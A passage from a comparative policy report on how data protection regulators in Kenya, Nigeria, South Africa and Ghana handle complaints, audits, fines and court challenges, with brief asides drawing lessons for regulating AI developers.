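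The ODPC still receives similar complaints about lenders. In its *Anderson Waithaka Maina versus Payablu Credit t/a Tumacash Limited* (2026), a man said that a lender had contacted him about a loan he had nothing to do with. A lender that pesters thousands of people may find it cheaper to compensate a handful of them than to change how it collects debts. The office could deal with the whole practice at once by opening an investigation on its own initiative, but its performance table lists only 13 investigations for 2024/25, compared with 2,071 complaints.

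We do not know how much of the KSh 30 million ordered in compensation people received, because the office's accounts would not show payments that go straight from a company to a complainant. To find out, the office would need to ask each complainant a few months after the order, which would not be expensive with fewer than 200 orders.

Court challenges partly explain why the office received so little in fines in 2024/25. The High Court ruled on Mulla Pride's and Regus's penalties only after that financial year ended. If both companies have since paid the amounts they still owed after the judgments, the office will have received almost KSh 5.5 million, about seven times its income from fines in 2024/25. Its next accounts should show whether they paid.

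### What the office did about the state

In 2024/25 the office carried out 46 audits and inspections, 31 of them in the public sector, one more than planned. It missed its target for private companies because some could not afford the accredited auditors. The annual report does not name the audited bodies or describe the findings, so it does not show whether the audits changed any ministry's conduct.

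Many public bodies may not even have registered. According to ODPC, Kassait asked the Auditor-General's staff at a conference in Mombasa to check registration whenever they audit a public body. The request was sensible for a small office, because government auditors already visit these bodies and can demand their records. The auditors can report a breach to Parliament, but only the commissioner can issue an enforcement notice.

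The most important example is e-Citizen, the platform Kenyans use to apply for passports, identity cards and driving licences. In 2023 President Ruto directed that all payments for government services go through it. In a special audit, the Auditor-General, Nancy Gathungu, received no evidence that the platform had registered with the data protection office, according to Nation's *Data safety fears as Gathungu flags weak controls on e-Citizen*. She also found no written contract with the organisation that processes the data and no framework for handling personal information.

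e-Citizen may have registered even though evidence of it is missing, and the office could check its own register in minutes. The office also knows the platform well, because it collects its registration fees through e-Citizen and moved five more of its services there in 2024/25. If the platform had not registered, an enforcement notice would have been the obvious response. The office may have issued one, or warned the platform privately, but every determination and penalty described in this section concerns a private company or individual.

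The office's position makes it hard to act against the state. It is funded through a ministry, and Gichana lists political interference and low public trust in its independence among the problems it has faced. Even its ordinary letters met resistance at first, and Kassait recalls that some institutions replied by asking, "Who are you?"

The clearest defeat for a state data project came from a court. In October 2021 the government was rolling out the Huduma Card, a new national identity card, without first assessing the risks to people's data in a data protection impact assessment, as the Act requires. Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights group, sued, and the High Court of Kenya quashed the roll-out in *Republic v Joe Mucheru, Cabinet Secretary Ministry of Information Communication and Technology* (2021). The commissioner, then less than a year into the job, took part only as an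 interested party. In 2025 Katiba Institute relied on the same legal duty to win an order for Worldcoin to delete Kenyans' biometric data, allAfrica reported.

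## What did Nigeria gain by licensing private firms to check compliance?

Nigeria's data protection commission relies mainly on companies to report on themselves, whereas Kenya's office mostly waits for people to complain. Each year the larger data controllers must hire a private firm, licensed by the commission, to audit how they handle personal data, and then file the audit. This has given the commission a register of more than 38,000 organisations and several thousand audits, mostly at the companies' expense. But it has published no evidence that it checks the audits, and by February 2026 it had reported only 11 significant enforcement actions.

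### Who appoints, directs and funds the commission

Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 declares the commission independent in its work, but gives the government a lot of influence over it. The president appoints its head, the national commissioner, on the recommendation of the minister for communications. The Act requires neither an open competition nor a vote in parliament, both of which Kenya has. The commissioner serves five years and can be reappointed once, so a commissioner who wants to be reappointed has a reason to stay on good terms with the minister. The minister can also issue general policy directives, which the commission must follow.

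A part-time council approves the commission's plans, reports and terms of employment. Its seven members are a retired judge (the chair), the commissioner, someone from the private sector, and one representative each from the justice ministry, the communications ministry, the central bank and a law enforcement agency. The last four may help the commission get the government's attention, but they are also a majority of the council, and they represent public bodies, which the commission is supposed to supervise.

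On paper, the commission keeps the levies, fees, penalties and fines it collects in a fund that pays for salaries and running costs. The Act also provides for a starting grant. The telecommunications regulator and the government's information technology agency each supply 40 per cent of it. After that, the Act does not guarantee the commission any treasury money, which is the Kenyan office's main source of funding.

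Practice may differ, because Olatunji, the commissioner, counts registration fees as government revenue. Audited accounts would show where the money went, and the Act requires the commission to send them to the National Assembly within six months of each year's end. The commission's annual report for 2025 contains no accounts or staff numbers (Nigeria Data Protection Commission, 2026), although the Assembly may have received the accounts separately.

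### How a company files its return

A commercial bank with 60,000 customers, for example, first registers with the commission, describing the data it holds, what it uses them for and how it protects them. Commercial banks belong to the top tier of controllers, along with telecommunications companies, insurers and any organisation that processes the data of more than 5,000 people in six months. Ministries, universities and larger hospitals are in the tier below, which starts at 1,000 people. Both tiers must file a return by 31 March each year, according to TEMPLARS's *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2026), a guide from a law firm that is also a licensed compliance firm.

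The bank chooses and pays a compliance firm, which completes the commission's template and files the return on the commission's website. The template covers governance, security, risk, transfers of data abroad and outside contractors. The bank also pays the commission a filing fee of one million naira, or about 700 dollars. The smallest organisations that must file pay a tenth of that. Filing late adds up to 50 per cent to the fee. A company that doesn't file risks a fine of ten million naira or two per cent of its annual revenue, whichever is greater.

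TEMPLARS's *Data Protection Compliance in Nigeria* (2025), the firm's guide for the previous year, says the commission issues an "audit trust mark" as proof of compliance after a successful submission. The description includes no requirement that commission staff test the audit first. If they don't, the mark shows only that the bank hired an auditor and sent in the form.

### How far the method reaches

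Osuagwu (2026) reported in *DATA GOVERNANCE* that by February 2026 the commission had registered 38,677 organisations, licensed 317 compliance firms and received 8,155 returns. It had concluded 246 investigations, which led to 11 significant enforcement actions. That is about one action for every 22 investigations, or one for every 3,500 registered organisations.

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission's annual report gives these figures for each year:

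| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered organisations | – | – | 36,052 | 38,661 |
| Licensed compliance firms | 138 | 163 | 246 | 306 |
| Investigations | 117 | 177 | 213 | 146 |
| Compliance revenue (million naira) | 94.4 | 325 | 1,500 | 4,990 |

The yearly investigations add up to 653, more than twice the number concluded, though some cases may appear in more than one year.

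The returns are harder to count. The annual report lists 3,451, 4,691 and 3,327 for the last three filing cycles, a total of 11,469, far more than the 8,155 the commission reported in January. The middle figure may be a running total, since Technology Times quoted Olatunji in December 2024 as saying the commission had received 4,701 so far. If so, filings rose in the latest cycle instead of falling.

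The commission received about 3,300 returns in the latest cycle, or roughly 11 for each licensed firm and one for every 12 registered organisations. Some of those organisations may be too small to have to file.

Olatunji himself thinks most organisations are still outside the system. In October 2026 he counted 41,000 filings and registrations, up from 630 in the commission's first year, but said they were less than 5 per cent of the expected level, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. This implies an expected level of more than 820,000, but he did not explain how he worked it out.

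### What the 7.2 billion naira covers

On 4 February 2026, days after Ekpeke reported compliance revenue of 5.2 billion naira, Osuagwu reported a total of 7.2 billion naira (about 5.1 million dollars) from registrations, compliance revenue and fines. IT Edge News.Africa's *Nigeria’s Data Regulator Enters a New Enforcement Era* (2026) later listed the same 7.2 billion among the commission's results for the second quarter of 2026. The 7.2 billion must be a running total, because it was reported before that quarter began in April.

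The extra two billion naira may be registration fees. Osuagwu lists registrations separately from compliance revenue, and Olatunji had earlier announced 1.5 million dollars in registration fees, which is about 2.1 billion naira. But The Podium Media's *Three Loan Shark Breaches a Day* attributes the same 1.5 million dollars to registrations and fines combined.

Another possible explanation is double counting. The four yearly revenue figures in the table add up to 6.9 billion naira, but they may be running totals too, in which case adding them counts the early revenue several times. Olatunji's December 2024 figure of 1.4 billion was for revenue "so far", and it is close to the table's 1.5 billion for 2024.

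None of these sources separates revenue from fees and fines, so their shares can only be estimated. By June 2024 seven firms had paid 400 million naira in penalties, which the commission calls remediation fees, according to Nairametrics' *Seven firms pay N400 million to NDPC as sanction for data breach* (2024). The commission has since publicised two larger penalties totalling 1.32 billion. If the companies paid both in full, all these penalties together would make up a third of the 5.2 billion, or a quarter of the 7.2 billion. Fees probably supplied most of the rest, but the amounts of the other penalties could change that estimate.

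### Large fines and quiet settlements

The Nigerian commission can impose much larger penalties than Kenya's office. Its maximum for major controllers is ten million naira or two per cent of annual revenue, whichever is greater, while Kenya's maximum is the lower of two limits.

In July 2025 the commission fined MultiChoice Nigeria, a pay-television company, 766.2 million naira (about 547,000 dollars) after finding that it had collected data intrusively and disproportionately and had unlawfully sent subscribers' data abroad. The fine was 14 times the largest that Kenya's office can impose. In 2024 the commission fined Fidelity Bank 555.8 million naira (about 400,000 dollars) for processing personal data without informed consent, using cookies without properly telling customers, and hiring contractors that did not comply with the law.

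BusinessDay reported that these penalties had contributed to the 5.2 billion naira in revenue, which suggests that the companies paid at least part of them, but it did not give the amounts or dates of any payments. The 400 million naira from the seven firms is better evidence of payment, because Olatunji said the commission had received it.

Nobody has reported how the other 235 concluded investigations ended. Some probably found no breach, and others may have ended in a warning or a promise to improve. The annual report calls the commission's approach "restorative rather than punitive", and the commission's head of finance calls it "Compliance First, Not Punishment" in ITWeb Africa's *Data protection becomes growth sector in Nigeria*. The report describes twelve common problems, such as privacy notices that companies have copied from each other, but doesn't name the companies or their penalties.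 This approach may be a sensible way to introduce a new law, but without published outcomes, outsiders can't tell a good settlement from an abandoned case.

The commission may also prefer settlements because a court could overturn its fines. Nigerian courts have ruled against other regulators that imposed penalties, holding that only a court can do so, according to TEMPLARS's *Navigating the Enforcement Framework under the Data Protection Act 2023*. The law firm thinks the commission may be safer because the Act lets it work like a tribunal, provided it hears the company first. But if the commission opens a case itself and then decides it, the company could argue that the commission is judging its own case. A company has 30 days to ask a court to review an order. Until a court rules on a large fine, we can't know whether the commission's power to impose fines would survive an appeal.

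### The notices of August 2025

In August 2025 the commission sent compliance notices to 1,368 organisations, according to Jones Day's *Nigeria Launches Investigations into Noncompliance with Nigeria Data Protection Act 2023*. BusinessDay later gave the number as 1,348. The list included 795 financial institutions, 392 insurance brokers, 136 gaming companies, 35 insurers and 10 pension companies. Each had 21 days to send four things:

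- proof that it had filed its return for 2024
- proof that it had registered
- the name and contact details of its data protection officer, the person responsible for compliance
- a summary of its security measures.

The commission should already have had the first two in its own records. It may have written to organisations missing from those records, which would have let them correct mistakes. The security summaries were more likely to contain new information, but a company's own summary is weak evidence that its measures work.

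Five months later the commission promised further action against defaulters, but neither BusinessDay nor the annual report states how many organisations had replied. Kenya's office did publish the response to its much smaller audit of digital lenders.

The next deadline was 30 May 2026. IT Edge News.Africa reports that the commission immediately sanctioned organisations that had not filed their 2025 returns by then, but it does not name them or give the amount of any penalty. The article praises the commission throughout, so its account needs confirmation. It also mentions formal investigations into Sterling Bank and the payments platform Remita. Their outcomes would be a better guide to whether enforcement has become stricter.

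### What the commission did about the state

Public bodies lag far behind companies in compliance. In June 2024 Olatunji put the rate above 55 per cent in the private sector and at 15 per cent in the public sector, up from 4 per cent at the start, according to Nairametrics. These rates are doubtful, because six months later he gave an overall rate of only 6 per cent. But the annual report also shows a large gap. Of the 2,224 audits it breaks down by sector, 897 came from finance and only 42 from the public sector.

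The government has mostly responded with instructions and training. In 2025 President Bola Tinubu directed all federal ministries and agencies to comply with the Act. On 27 July 2026 the office of the Secretary to the Government sent them a circular repeating this instruction. *FG steps up data privacy enforcement in MDAs* (Nnamani, 2026) presents this as tougher enforcement. The government also ordered every agency to appoint a data protection officer (Diarra, 2026, *Nigeria Forces Every Government Agency to Appoint a Data Protection Officer*). The Act had already required major controllers to do this for three years, which suggests that many agencies had ignored it.

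The commission reported training 54,180 people in 2025, of whom 40,000 were civil servants in one state, Benue. In 2026, according to IT Edge News.Africa, it began auditing the security of ministries and agencies, with simulated attacks and compulsory upgrades of old systems. If that account is right, these audits are its strongest action towards government bodies. But every penalty in these sources with a named recipient was against a private company.

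### More auditors, or more paperwork?

The commission licenses private auditors because it has limited staff and resources for a country of more than 220 million people, according to Ibukunoluwa Owa, who heads its regulations unit (THISDAY, *Data Protection*, 2026). Olatunji has complained that some of the employees he trains emigrate, allAfrica reported. By November 2026 there were 367 licensed firms, up from 17 at the start. Companies pay for the audits, so each new firm adds auditors without adding to the commission's wage bill.

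The audits could also prevent harm that a complaints system would miss, because an auditor may find an insecure database before anyone steals from it. A small agency can use the returns to see which organisations hold sensitive data and where their weaknesses are. The organisations that did not file are obvious ones to investigate first.

These benefits depend on honest audits, but the auditors have a conflict of interest. It would be just as serious if AI developers paid for their own audits. The company being audited chooses the firm, pays it and can hire a different one next year, so a firm that reports serious failures may lose the client. Many firms also sell advice, so the firm that wrote a bank's privacy policy may later audit it. TEMPLARS ends its guide to the returns by offering help with "other data protection needs". Olatunji told the firms that the July circular to ministries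 had opened up consulting opportunities for them.

The commission earns the same filing fee from a careless audit as from a careful one, and rejecting a return takes staff time. But if fines stay in its fund, as the Act provides, it has a reason to pursue large cases. The MultiChoice fine equalled the filing fees of 766 companies in the highest fee band. Fees are still the easier income, because companies pay them every year and seldom have a reason to fight them in court.

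In 2025 the commission's revenue roughly tripled, whether or not the yearly figures are running totals, while its investigations fell by almost a third. This would be consistent with fee income drawing effort away from enforcement, but it is only one year, and the commission may have been working on larger cases. The commission also gave companies an extra 60 days to file their 2025 returns, according to Onyido (2026), in *Updates On The Recent Activities And Other Developments In The Data Privacy*. It gave up two months of late charges by doing so, which is some evidence that it does not put revenue first.

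The best evidence on audit quality comes from a two-day course for compliance firms in November 2026. One of the trainers, Timothy Ogele, said there had been "a lot of gaps in compliance audits" because auditors lacked understanding or followed the wrong procedures, THISDAY reported. An auditor on the course said there were many things the firms had not been doing well. The commission ran the course with Meta, apparently under the programme that followed their settlement.

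Someone must have looked at enough audits to notice these gaps, but that does not mean anyone checks returns routinely. Olatunji warned the firms that he would revoke their licences for false or misleading reports, but none of these sources reports a revocation. The annual report does not state how many returns the commission's staff reviewed, rejected or audited again. Its survey of licensed firms has fifteen questions, none about whether the commission has ever checked their work.

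The commission could find out how good the audits are by repeating a random sample of them with its own staff. A 2% sample of the latest returns would mean about 67 audits a year, fewer than half the number of investigations it reported for 2025. If it published how often its findings differed from the firms', companies and their customers would know how far to trust the mark. The firms would also have a reason to be careful with every client, because they could not predict which audits the commission would repeat.

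## Why do so few South African investigations end in fines?

South Africa's Information Regulator can fine an organisation up to ten million rand (about $590,000), but in practice only after the organisation has ignored an order to fix the problem, so one that breaks the law and then obeys the order in time pays nothing. The regulator also issues few of these orders. By September 2026 it had announced six fines and confirmed payment of only two, which totalled R200,000 (about $11,800). It had imposed four of the six, including the two largest, on public bodies, whereas all the known penalties in Kenya and Nigeria were imposed on private companies.

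### Who appoints and pays the regulator

Under the *Protection of Personal Information Act* (2013), or POPIA, the regulator has a chair and four other members. A multiparty committee of the National Assembly nominates them, the Assembly votes, and the president appoints them for renewable terms of up to five years. Removing a member requires an Assembly committee to find misconduct, incapacity or incompetence and a majority of the Assembly to vote for removal, so a minister cannot dismiss members over a decision he or she dislikes.

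In June 2026 Parliament's justice committee interviewed seven candidates for two vacancies at the regulator and agreed unanimously on whom to recommend (Parliament of South Africa, 2026). The vacancies had left the regulator with three members, the minimum for a meeting. At least one member must sit on the Enforcement Committee, which recommends action in individual cases, and that member may not take part when the regulator decides on the recommendation. Read strictly, the Act meant that only two members could take part in decisions that require three. The regulator still served an enforcement notice on a Johannesburg college in May 2026. The members may have decided that case earlier or may read the rule differently, but a company could raise the point as a ground of appeal.

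Parliament approves the regulator's budget, but while the regulator was a branch of the justice department, it was also affected by the department's problems. When ransomware hit the department in 2021, the regulator's website went down for three days and its email stopped working, ITWeb reported.

The regulator keeps none of the fines it imposes. They go to the National Revenue Fund, the government's main account, whereas Kenya's office receives the penalties it imposes and Nigeria's law lets the commission keep them. South Africa's arrangement protects the regulator from the suspicion that it fines organisations for income. But the regulator must pay lawyers from its own budget to defend a fine in court, and it receives none of the fine even if it wins.

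### From complaint to fine

Anyone can complain in writing, and the regulator must help people who have trouble doing so. It can also open an investigation or assess an organisation's compliance without a complaint. It may try to settle a complaint, or drop one that is trivial or too old. If it investigates, it can summon witnesses and demand documents with the same force as the High Court. It can also search premises with a warrant, though it must usually give the occupier seven days' notice.

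The regulator can then send the case to the Enforcement Committee, whose chair must be a judge or an experienced magistrate or lawyer. The committee makes a finding and recommends what to do. After considering the recommendation, the regulator's members may serve an enforcement notice, which can go as far as ordering the organisation to stop using the data.

This committee reviews the investigators' work before the regulator acts on it, which should help in court. But it still has no final rules of procedure for data protection cases, which the Information Regulator plans to publish by March 2027. The regulator also aims to finalise only 40 per cent of the committee's recommendations on time in 2026/27, after finalising all of them on time in 2024/25.

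An organisation has 30 days to appeal to the High Court against an enforcement notice. The notice normally cannot take effect until those 30 days have passed, and an appeal suspends it until the court decides. In urgent cases the regulator can demand compliance after three days.

An organisation that fails to comply commits an offence, and the regulator can then serve an infringement notice, which carries the fine. The organisation has another 30 days to pay, agree on instalments or choose a criminal trial. If it does none of these, the regulator can file a statement of the debt with a court, which has the force of a civil judgment under the Act. People who want compensation have to go to court, although the regulator can sue on their behalf.

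### Why timely compliance rules out a fine

The regulator can fine an organisation only for an alleged offence, and most breaches of POPIA are not offences. Offences include obstructing the regulator, giving it false information and misusing people's account numbers. An organisation that has weak security or carelessly publishes personal details breaks the law, but the regulator can fine it only if it then disobeys an enforcement notice about the breach.

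The law firm Werksmans has suggested that Parliament may have meant the section on fines to fill this gap, because that section refers to offences in general terms. The regulator reads its powers more narrowly. Its chair, Tlakula, said at an August 2026 briefing that the regulator cannot fine an organisation that complies within the time allowed, according to Moonstone's *Information Regulator sounds alarm over data breaches* (2026).

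The rule can produce odd results. In 2024 a ransomware attack encrypted the systems of the South African Bureau of Standards, a public body. The regulator assessed the bureau and found that it had left known security weaknesses unrepaired, had no plan for responding to incidents and collected more information than it needed. The bureau was given 90 days to correct these failings and will pay nothing if it does. Blouberg, a rural municipality, had far less extensive failings. It exposed one former employee's details on its website, but it then ignored the regulator's notice and was fined R500,000.

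### Few fines, and few notices

The regulator received more than 3,800 complaints in the last year, and by the end of August 2026 organisations had notified it of more than 8,000 data breaches. Yearly notifications rose from 202 in 2021/22 to 2,374 in 2024/25 and 2,898 in the first eleven months of 2025/26, according to Franklyn (2026), a consultant at the law firm Bowmans. The regulator's latest count averages roughly 250 a month, about the same as the year before, so notifications may now have levelled off.

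Only a small part of this leads to a formal investigation. In March 2026 the regulator reported ten investigations prompted by complaints and 35 assessments it had started itself. It resolves simple complaints with a basic intervention, which may be all most of them need.

The *Enforcement Notices* page on the Information Regulator's website lists seven data protection notices between May 2023 and May 2026. They went to the police, the justice department, the education department, the pharmacy chain Dis-Chem, a company called FT Rams, WhatsApp and the Johannesburg college. The page leaves out notices to Blouberg, the Bureau of Standards and the medical testing company Lancet Laboratories. The Electoral Commission presumably received a notice too, since the regulator fined it. That makes eleven known notices, six of which led to fines.

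More than half of the known notices therefore ended in a fine. The true share may be much lower, because a notice that an organisation obeys is less likely to reach the news. Even so, most cases end long before the rule about timely compliance applies. If Parliament let the regulator fine organisations immediately, the number of fines would rise only slightly unless the regulator also completed more investigations.

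| Organisation | Fine | Position by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | R5 million | Before the courts since 2023 |
| Department of Basic Education | R5 million | High Court set it aside; regulator seeking an appeal |
| Blouberg municipality | R500,000 | High Court cut it to R250,000 |
| Electoral Commission | R100,000 | Paid |
| Lancet Laboratories | R100,000 | Paid |
| FT Rams | R100,000 | Unpaid when last reported; regulator suing |

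The six fines totalled R10.8 million, and confirmed payments came to about 2 per cent of that. The amounts for Lancet and FT Rams come from the regulator's November 2025 briefing, as reported by Moyo (2025) in *InfoReg exposes POPIA violators as data breaches mount*, but Franklyn gives R200,000 for each.

Lancet's fine of R100,000, about $5,900, was one per cent of the legal maximum. The company had not told the regulator or the people affected about several data breaches, and had then failed to comply with the enforcement notice. A large laboratory business could treat that fine as a minor expense, and may have worried more about the publicity.

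The Blouberg case shows that courts will look closely at larger fines. The municipality did not obey the enforcement notice in time or pay the fine, so the regulator filed its statement of the debt with the High Court in Polokwane. The judge thought R500,000 was excessive and reduced it. According to the Information Regulator (2026), this was because the breach affected one person, the municipality had since removed the information, and it was the municipality's first violation. Kenya's High Court halved the fine on Regus, the office rental company, partly for the same reason.

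POPIA already requires the regulator to consider the number of people affected and any earlier offences when it sets a fine. A published scale showing how it weighs these factors would make its fines easier to defend. The regulator also cannot assume that filing a statement is a formality, even if the Act's wording suggests it is.

### Fining the department that housed it

The regulator issued its first fine against the justice department while it was still a branch of that department. According to the law firm Michalsons, the 2021 attack had exposed the department's failure to secure the data of more than 250,000 people. In May 2023 the Information Regulator gave the department 31 days to prove that it had renewed its licences for antivirus, intrusion detection and security monitoring software. It also ordered the department to discipline the officials who had let the licences lapse.

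The department had sent no report by the 9 June deadline, and on 3 July the regulator fined it R5 million, according to Webber Wentzel's *Information Regulator takes action against Department of Justice and Constitutional Development* (2023). The department had not appealed in time. Its director-general told Parliament that a staff member had made a mistake, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Justice department to challenge R5 million fine in court* (2023). In September 2023 the department asked the High Court to review both the notice and the fine, arguing that the notice did not comply with POPIA. Almost three years later the case was still before the courts.

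This is strong evidence that the regulator was willing to confront the part of government it depended on most. Parliament's role in choosing and removing its members may have helped, though one case is not enough to establish that. The evidence of results is much weaker, because it is unclear whether the department ever renewed the licences. Renewing them would do more for the people whose data the department holds than a fine would.

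A fine is in any case a weak penalty for a national department, because the money would move from one public account to another and the officials responsible would lose nothing. The order to discipline those officials was probably the more threatening part of the notice.

The regulator has continued to pursue public officials. In February 2026 a judicial commission investigating corruption in the criminal justice system referred a former city manager of Ekurhuleni, a large municipality near Johannesburg, for alleged misuse of personal information. By the end of August the regulator had finished its investigation and sent the case to the Enforcement Committee.

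### The school results case

The regulator's most serious defeat concerned the results of matric, the national examination at the end of secondary school, which newspapers have printed for generations. In January 2022, with the parties' agreement, the High Court ordered that publication continue with examination numbers but without names. According to Judge Tolmay (2025) in *Information Regulator v Minister of Basic Education and Others*, the regulator contributed to that order.

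The regulator later drafted a report objecting to this form of publication too, and the education department replied in January 2024. The regulator issued its enforcement notice ten months later, in November, the department's busiest time of year. It ordered the department not to publish the 2024 results in newspapers. From 2025 the department would need consent from every candidate or guardian and would have to redesign the examination numbers so that classmates could not identify each other, according to Moonstone's *Matric results*.

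The regulator was concerned that schools allocate the numbers in sequence and candidates sit in the same order. A pupil with the number 2047 who remembers who sat one place ahead could look up 2046 in the newspaper.

The department appealed, but served its papers on the regulator about a week late. The regulator had received nothing by 19 December, and on 23 December it fined the department R5 million. In January 2025 the regulator asked the High Court for an urgent order to stop publication. Judge Tolmay refused to hear the request as urgent because the regulator had created the urgency itself by delaying. Tolmay also found no evidence that any learner had complained or suffered harm, and ordered the regulator to pay its opponents' legal costs.

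On 12 December 2025 a full bench of the High Court excused the department's lateness and set aside the enforcement notice and the fine. According to Michalsons' summary of the judgment, the court held that information is personal only if it identifies someone "without more", and that an examination number does not. Judge Omphemetse Mooki called the regulator's theory "akin to a poorly constructed thought experiment" and said no empirical evidence supported it.

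Some data lawyers argue in ITWeb that the court defined personal information too narrowly, and that the law should protect anyone whom others could identify by reasonably foreseeable means. Their argument has some force, because classmates are the people most likely to look up each other's marks and the best placed to work out the numbers.

But the regulator could have tested its theory before issuing the notice. It could have given former pupils from a few schools an old newspaper and counted how many of their classmates' results they could find. The test would have taken a few days and produced either the missing evidence or a reason to drop the case. An AI agency that ordered a developer to change a model because of an untested theory of harm could lose in the same way.

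In June 2026 the High Court refused the regulator permission to appeal and again ordered it to pay costs, including those of senior counsel, ITWeb reported. The regulator has since gone to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

### What litigation costs a small regulator

The regulator has now lost three rounds of the school results case, and each time it was ordered to pay its opponents' costs as well as its own. It has not published the total, but a bill of one million rand would use about a quarter of its yearly budget for legal services. The case also occupies legal staff who could be preparing other cases.

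A test case can be worth this expense if it settles a question that affects many organisations. Hospitals, banks and researchers often replace names with numbers, so they would benefit from knowing when a number counts as personal information. But the regulator would be defending a theory for which it gathered no evidence, and a defeat in the Supreme Court of Appeal would bind every High Court.

Direct marketing looks like a better subject for a test case. The regulator has sent two matters, involving the insurer OUTsurance and the telecommunications company MTN, to its Enforcement Committee. They should help settle whether POPIA's limits on electronic marketing cover telephone calls, which the industry disputes. About a tenth of last year's complaints, some 380, concerned direct marketing, and the regulator can use them as evidence that the practice bothers people.

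### Is correction enough?

Correcting faults without punishment suits a regulator with few staff, because an organisation that only has to fix a fault has less reason to go to court. Fixing the fault also makes the people whose data the organisation holds safer. The regulator has recently started writing to organisations to ask them to show how they comply before anyone complains. These letters cost far less than a lawsuit, and Moonstone reports that they have already uncovered serious problems in some places.

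The main weakness is that companies are not fined for a first breach. A company that knows this can put off spending on security until the regulator writes to it, which may never happen because there are so few investigations. Fixing the security later does little for people whose details have already leaked.

Correction also depends on someone checking that it happened. In its 2026/27 plan, the regulator intends to follow up every organisation it assessed the year before under the access-to-information law. It sets no such target for data protection, where all its targets concern handling complaints.

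The regulator cannot issue fines under the access-to-information law. If an official ignores a notice, the regulator must open a criminal case, and the police may not know the offence. In 2026 only 417 of 853 public bodies filed their required annual reports on time, up from 358 the year before. The regulator believes that some bodies disregard its recommendations because they expect no consequences. Other factors, such as a lack of staff in small municipalities, could also explain the poor record, but it gives little reason to think that advice alone is enough.

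It is sensible to let organisations correct minor or first breaches before fining them. This is harder to justify when an organisation knew about a serious weakness and did not fix it, as the regulator found at the Bureau of Standards. The law could allow immediate fines in those cases and keep the present procedure for the rest.

The regulator wants to go further and remove the guaranteed chance to comply before any sanction, according to Franklyn. *South Africa's Information Regulator* (Burger-Smidt, 2026) reports that Parliament's justice committee was still waiting for the regulator's proposals in May 2026. The regulator plans to submit them by March 2027 to the justice minister, whose department is still contesting the first fine.

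## Why did Ghana declare a year of enforcement only in 2026, under a law passed in 2012?

Ghana's Data Protection Commission announced crackdowns in 2017, 2022 and 2023 before it declared 2026 "a year of enforcement". We know of only one conviction in that time, in 2017, when a court fined a hotel manager 600 cedis because the hotel had not registered. The commission cannot fine anyone itself, so every fine depends on prosecutors and a court. By early December 2026 the new campaign had brought a rush of registrations, but no fine or conviction that we know of.

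### A commission that has to go to court

The *Data Protection Act, 2012* puts the commission under a board of eleven. Six members represent state bodies, including the communications ministry, the central bank and the telecommunications regulator. The president appoints all eleven and can remove any of them by letter. The Act sets no grounds for removal, whereas removing a member of South Africa's regulator requires a vote in the National Assembly. The president also appoints the commission's staff, including the executive director who runs it.

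The communications minister can give the board directives "on matters of policy", a phrase the Act does not define. The minister also sets registration fees and approves board members' allowances. The minister can sign a certificate exempting data processing from the Act on grounds as broad as "public interest", although anyone directly affected can challenge the certificate in the High Court.

The commission can receive money from Parliament, donations, income from its own work, and any other money the finance minister approves. The Act does not guarantee it a minimum amount from any of these.

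Every data controller, including each government department, must register and renew its registration every two years. Processing personal data without registering is a crime punishable by a fine of up to 250 penalty units, up to two years in prison, or both. A penalty unit is currently 12 cedis, so the largest fine for not registering is 3,000 cedis, or about $250 at the exchange rate in *Data Protection Compliance in Ghana*, a May 2023 guide by the law firm Templars. Ignoring an enforcement notice can bring a fine of 150 units or a year in prison. Offences with no specified penalty carry a fine of up to 5,000 units or up to ten years in prison.

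Only a court can impose these penalties. The commission can order an organisation to correct or delete data, and it can cancel a registration. A hospital or bank that lost its registration could not legally process any personal data, so it would in effect have to close. Cancellation is too drastic for most breaches, and it can't be used against an organisation that never registered.

### Three crackdowns and one conviction

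Registration did not open until 1 May 2015, according to Graphic Online's *Data Protection Commission to drag 177 companies to court*. Existing organisations had three months to register, and the commission gave them three more when they asked. Graphic Online reported that the commission's first executive director, Teki Akuetteh Falconer, later told a public forum that only 500 had registered. Antwi-Boasiako's presentation on the Act, published by the UN trade agency UNCTAD, listed the cost of registration, a shortage of money and a lack of government commitment among the early obstacles.

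The one completed prosecution began with a report to the police in October 2016. The police sent final notices to organisations that had not registered, and took the Golden Tulip Hotel in Accra to court. The hotel pleaded guilty, and its lawyer said it had paid some money towards registration that morning, according to Graphic Online's *Golden Tulip convicted over data processing*. The judge gave it about a week to finish registering. On 9 March 2017, after the hotel had registered, he fined its general manager, Paul Kavanagh, 50 penalty units (600 cedis), according to Daily Post's *Court fines Golden Tulip General Manager GHC600*. Since the hotel registered before the fine was imposed, the summons probably did more than the fine to get it registered.

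In June 2017 the commission published the names of 177 unregistered institutions and said it had started action to prosecute their officials. The institutions included 89 hotels, 50 hospitals and 25 airlines. State hospitals were on the list too, including the country's main teaching hospitals and those of the army and the police. The list was out of date, as Graphic Online found that two of the airlines were defunct and a third no longer operated in Ghana.

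The police summoned four of the organisations. Peace FM Online reported that two of them, including the state-owned Korle Bu hospital, were already registering. So publishing the names may have had some effect, but we know of no trial that followed.

The next director, as far as these reports show, was Patricia Adusei-Poku. In January 2022 she announced new prosecutions and said the Attorney-General had agreed to provide a prosecutor, according to B&FT's *Data Protection Commission to crack down on defaulting organisations* (2022). She also wanted a fast-track court for data protection cases. At the end of 2023 the commission still described preparations for that court as "far advanced", according to BusinessGhana's *DPC releases its end of year statement*.

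In August 2023, police and commission staff arrested managers from an electronics dealer, a fast-food chain and a law firm, and told a lender and a hospital to report for questioning, according to Commey's *Three managers picked up; two others invited for breaching data protection law*. The hospital, Bemuah Royal, had been on the 2017 list of organisations the commission publicly threatened with prosecution, and was now accused again of not registering.

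On 28 September the police arrested five more people, from two clinics, a school and two other businesses. One clinic, Careflight, was charged with failing to appoint a data protection supervisor, according to BusinessGhana's *DPC continues enforcement of data protection laws*. But the section of the Act that the charge relied on says only that a controller "may" appoint one, so the clinic could have contested the charge on that ground. Templars had already pointed out that the commission was refusing to register organisations without a supervisor, although the Act does not require one.

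By then the August files were with the Attorney-General's office. In December the commission said prosecutors were taking the cases to court. We do not know of a verdict in any of them.

Newspapers could have missed a conviction. The commission has to produce an annual report with audited accounts, which the minister passes to Parliament. Reports that listed each year's registrations and prosecutions would settle whether anyone was convicted. Without them, what is known of the commission's history comes mostly from press statements, which cover campaign launches much better than results.

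### What happened in 2026

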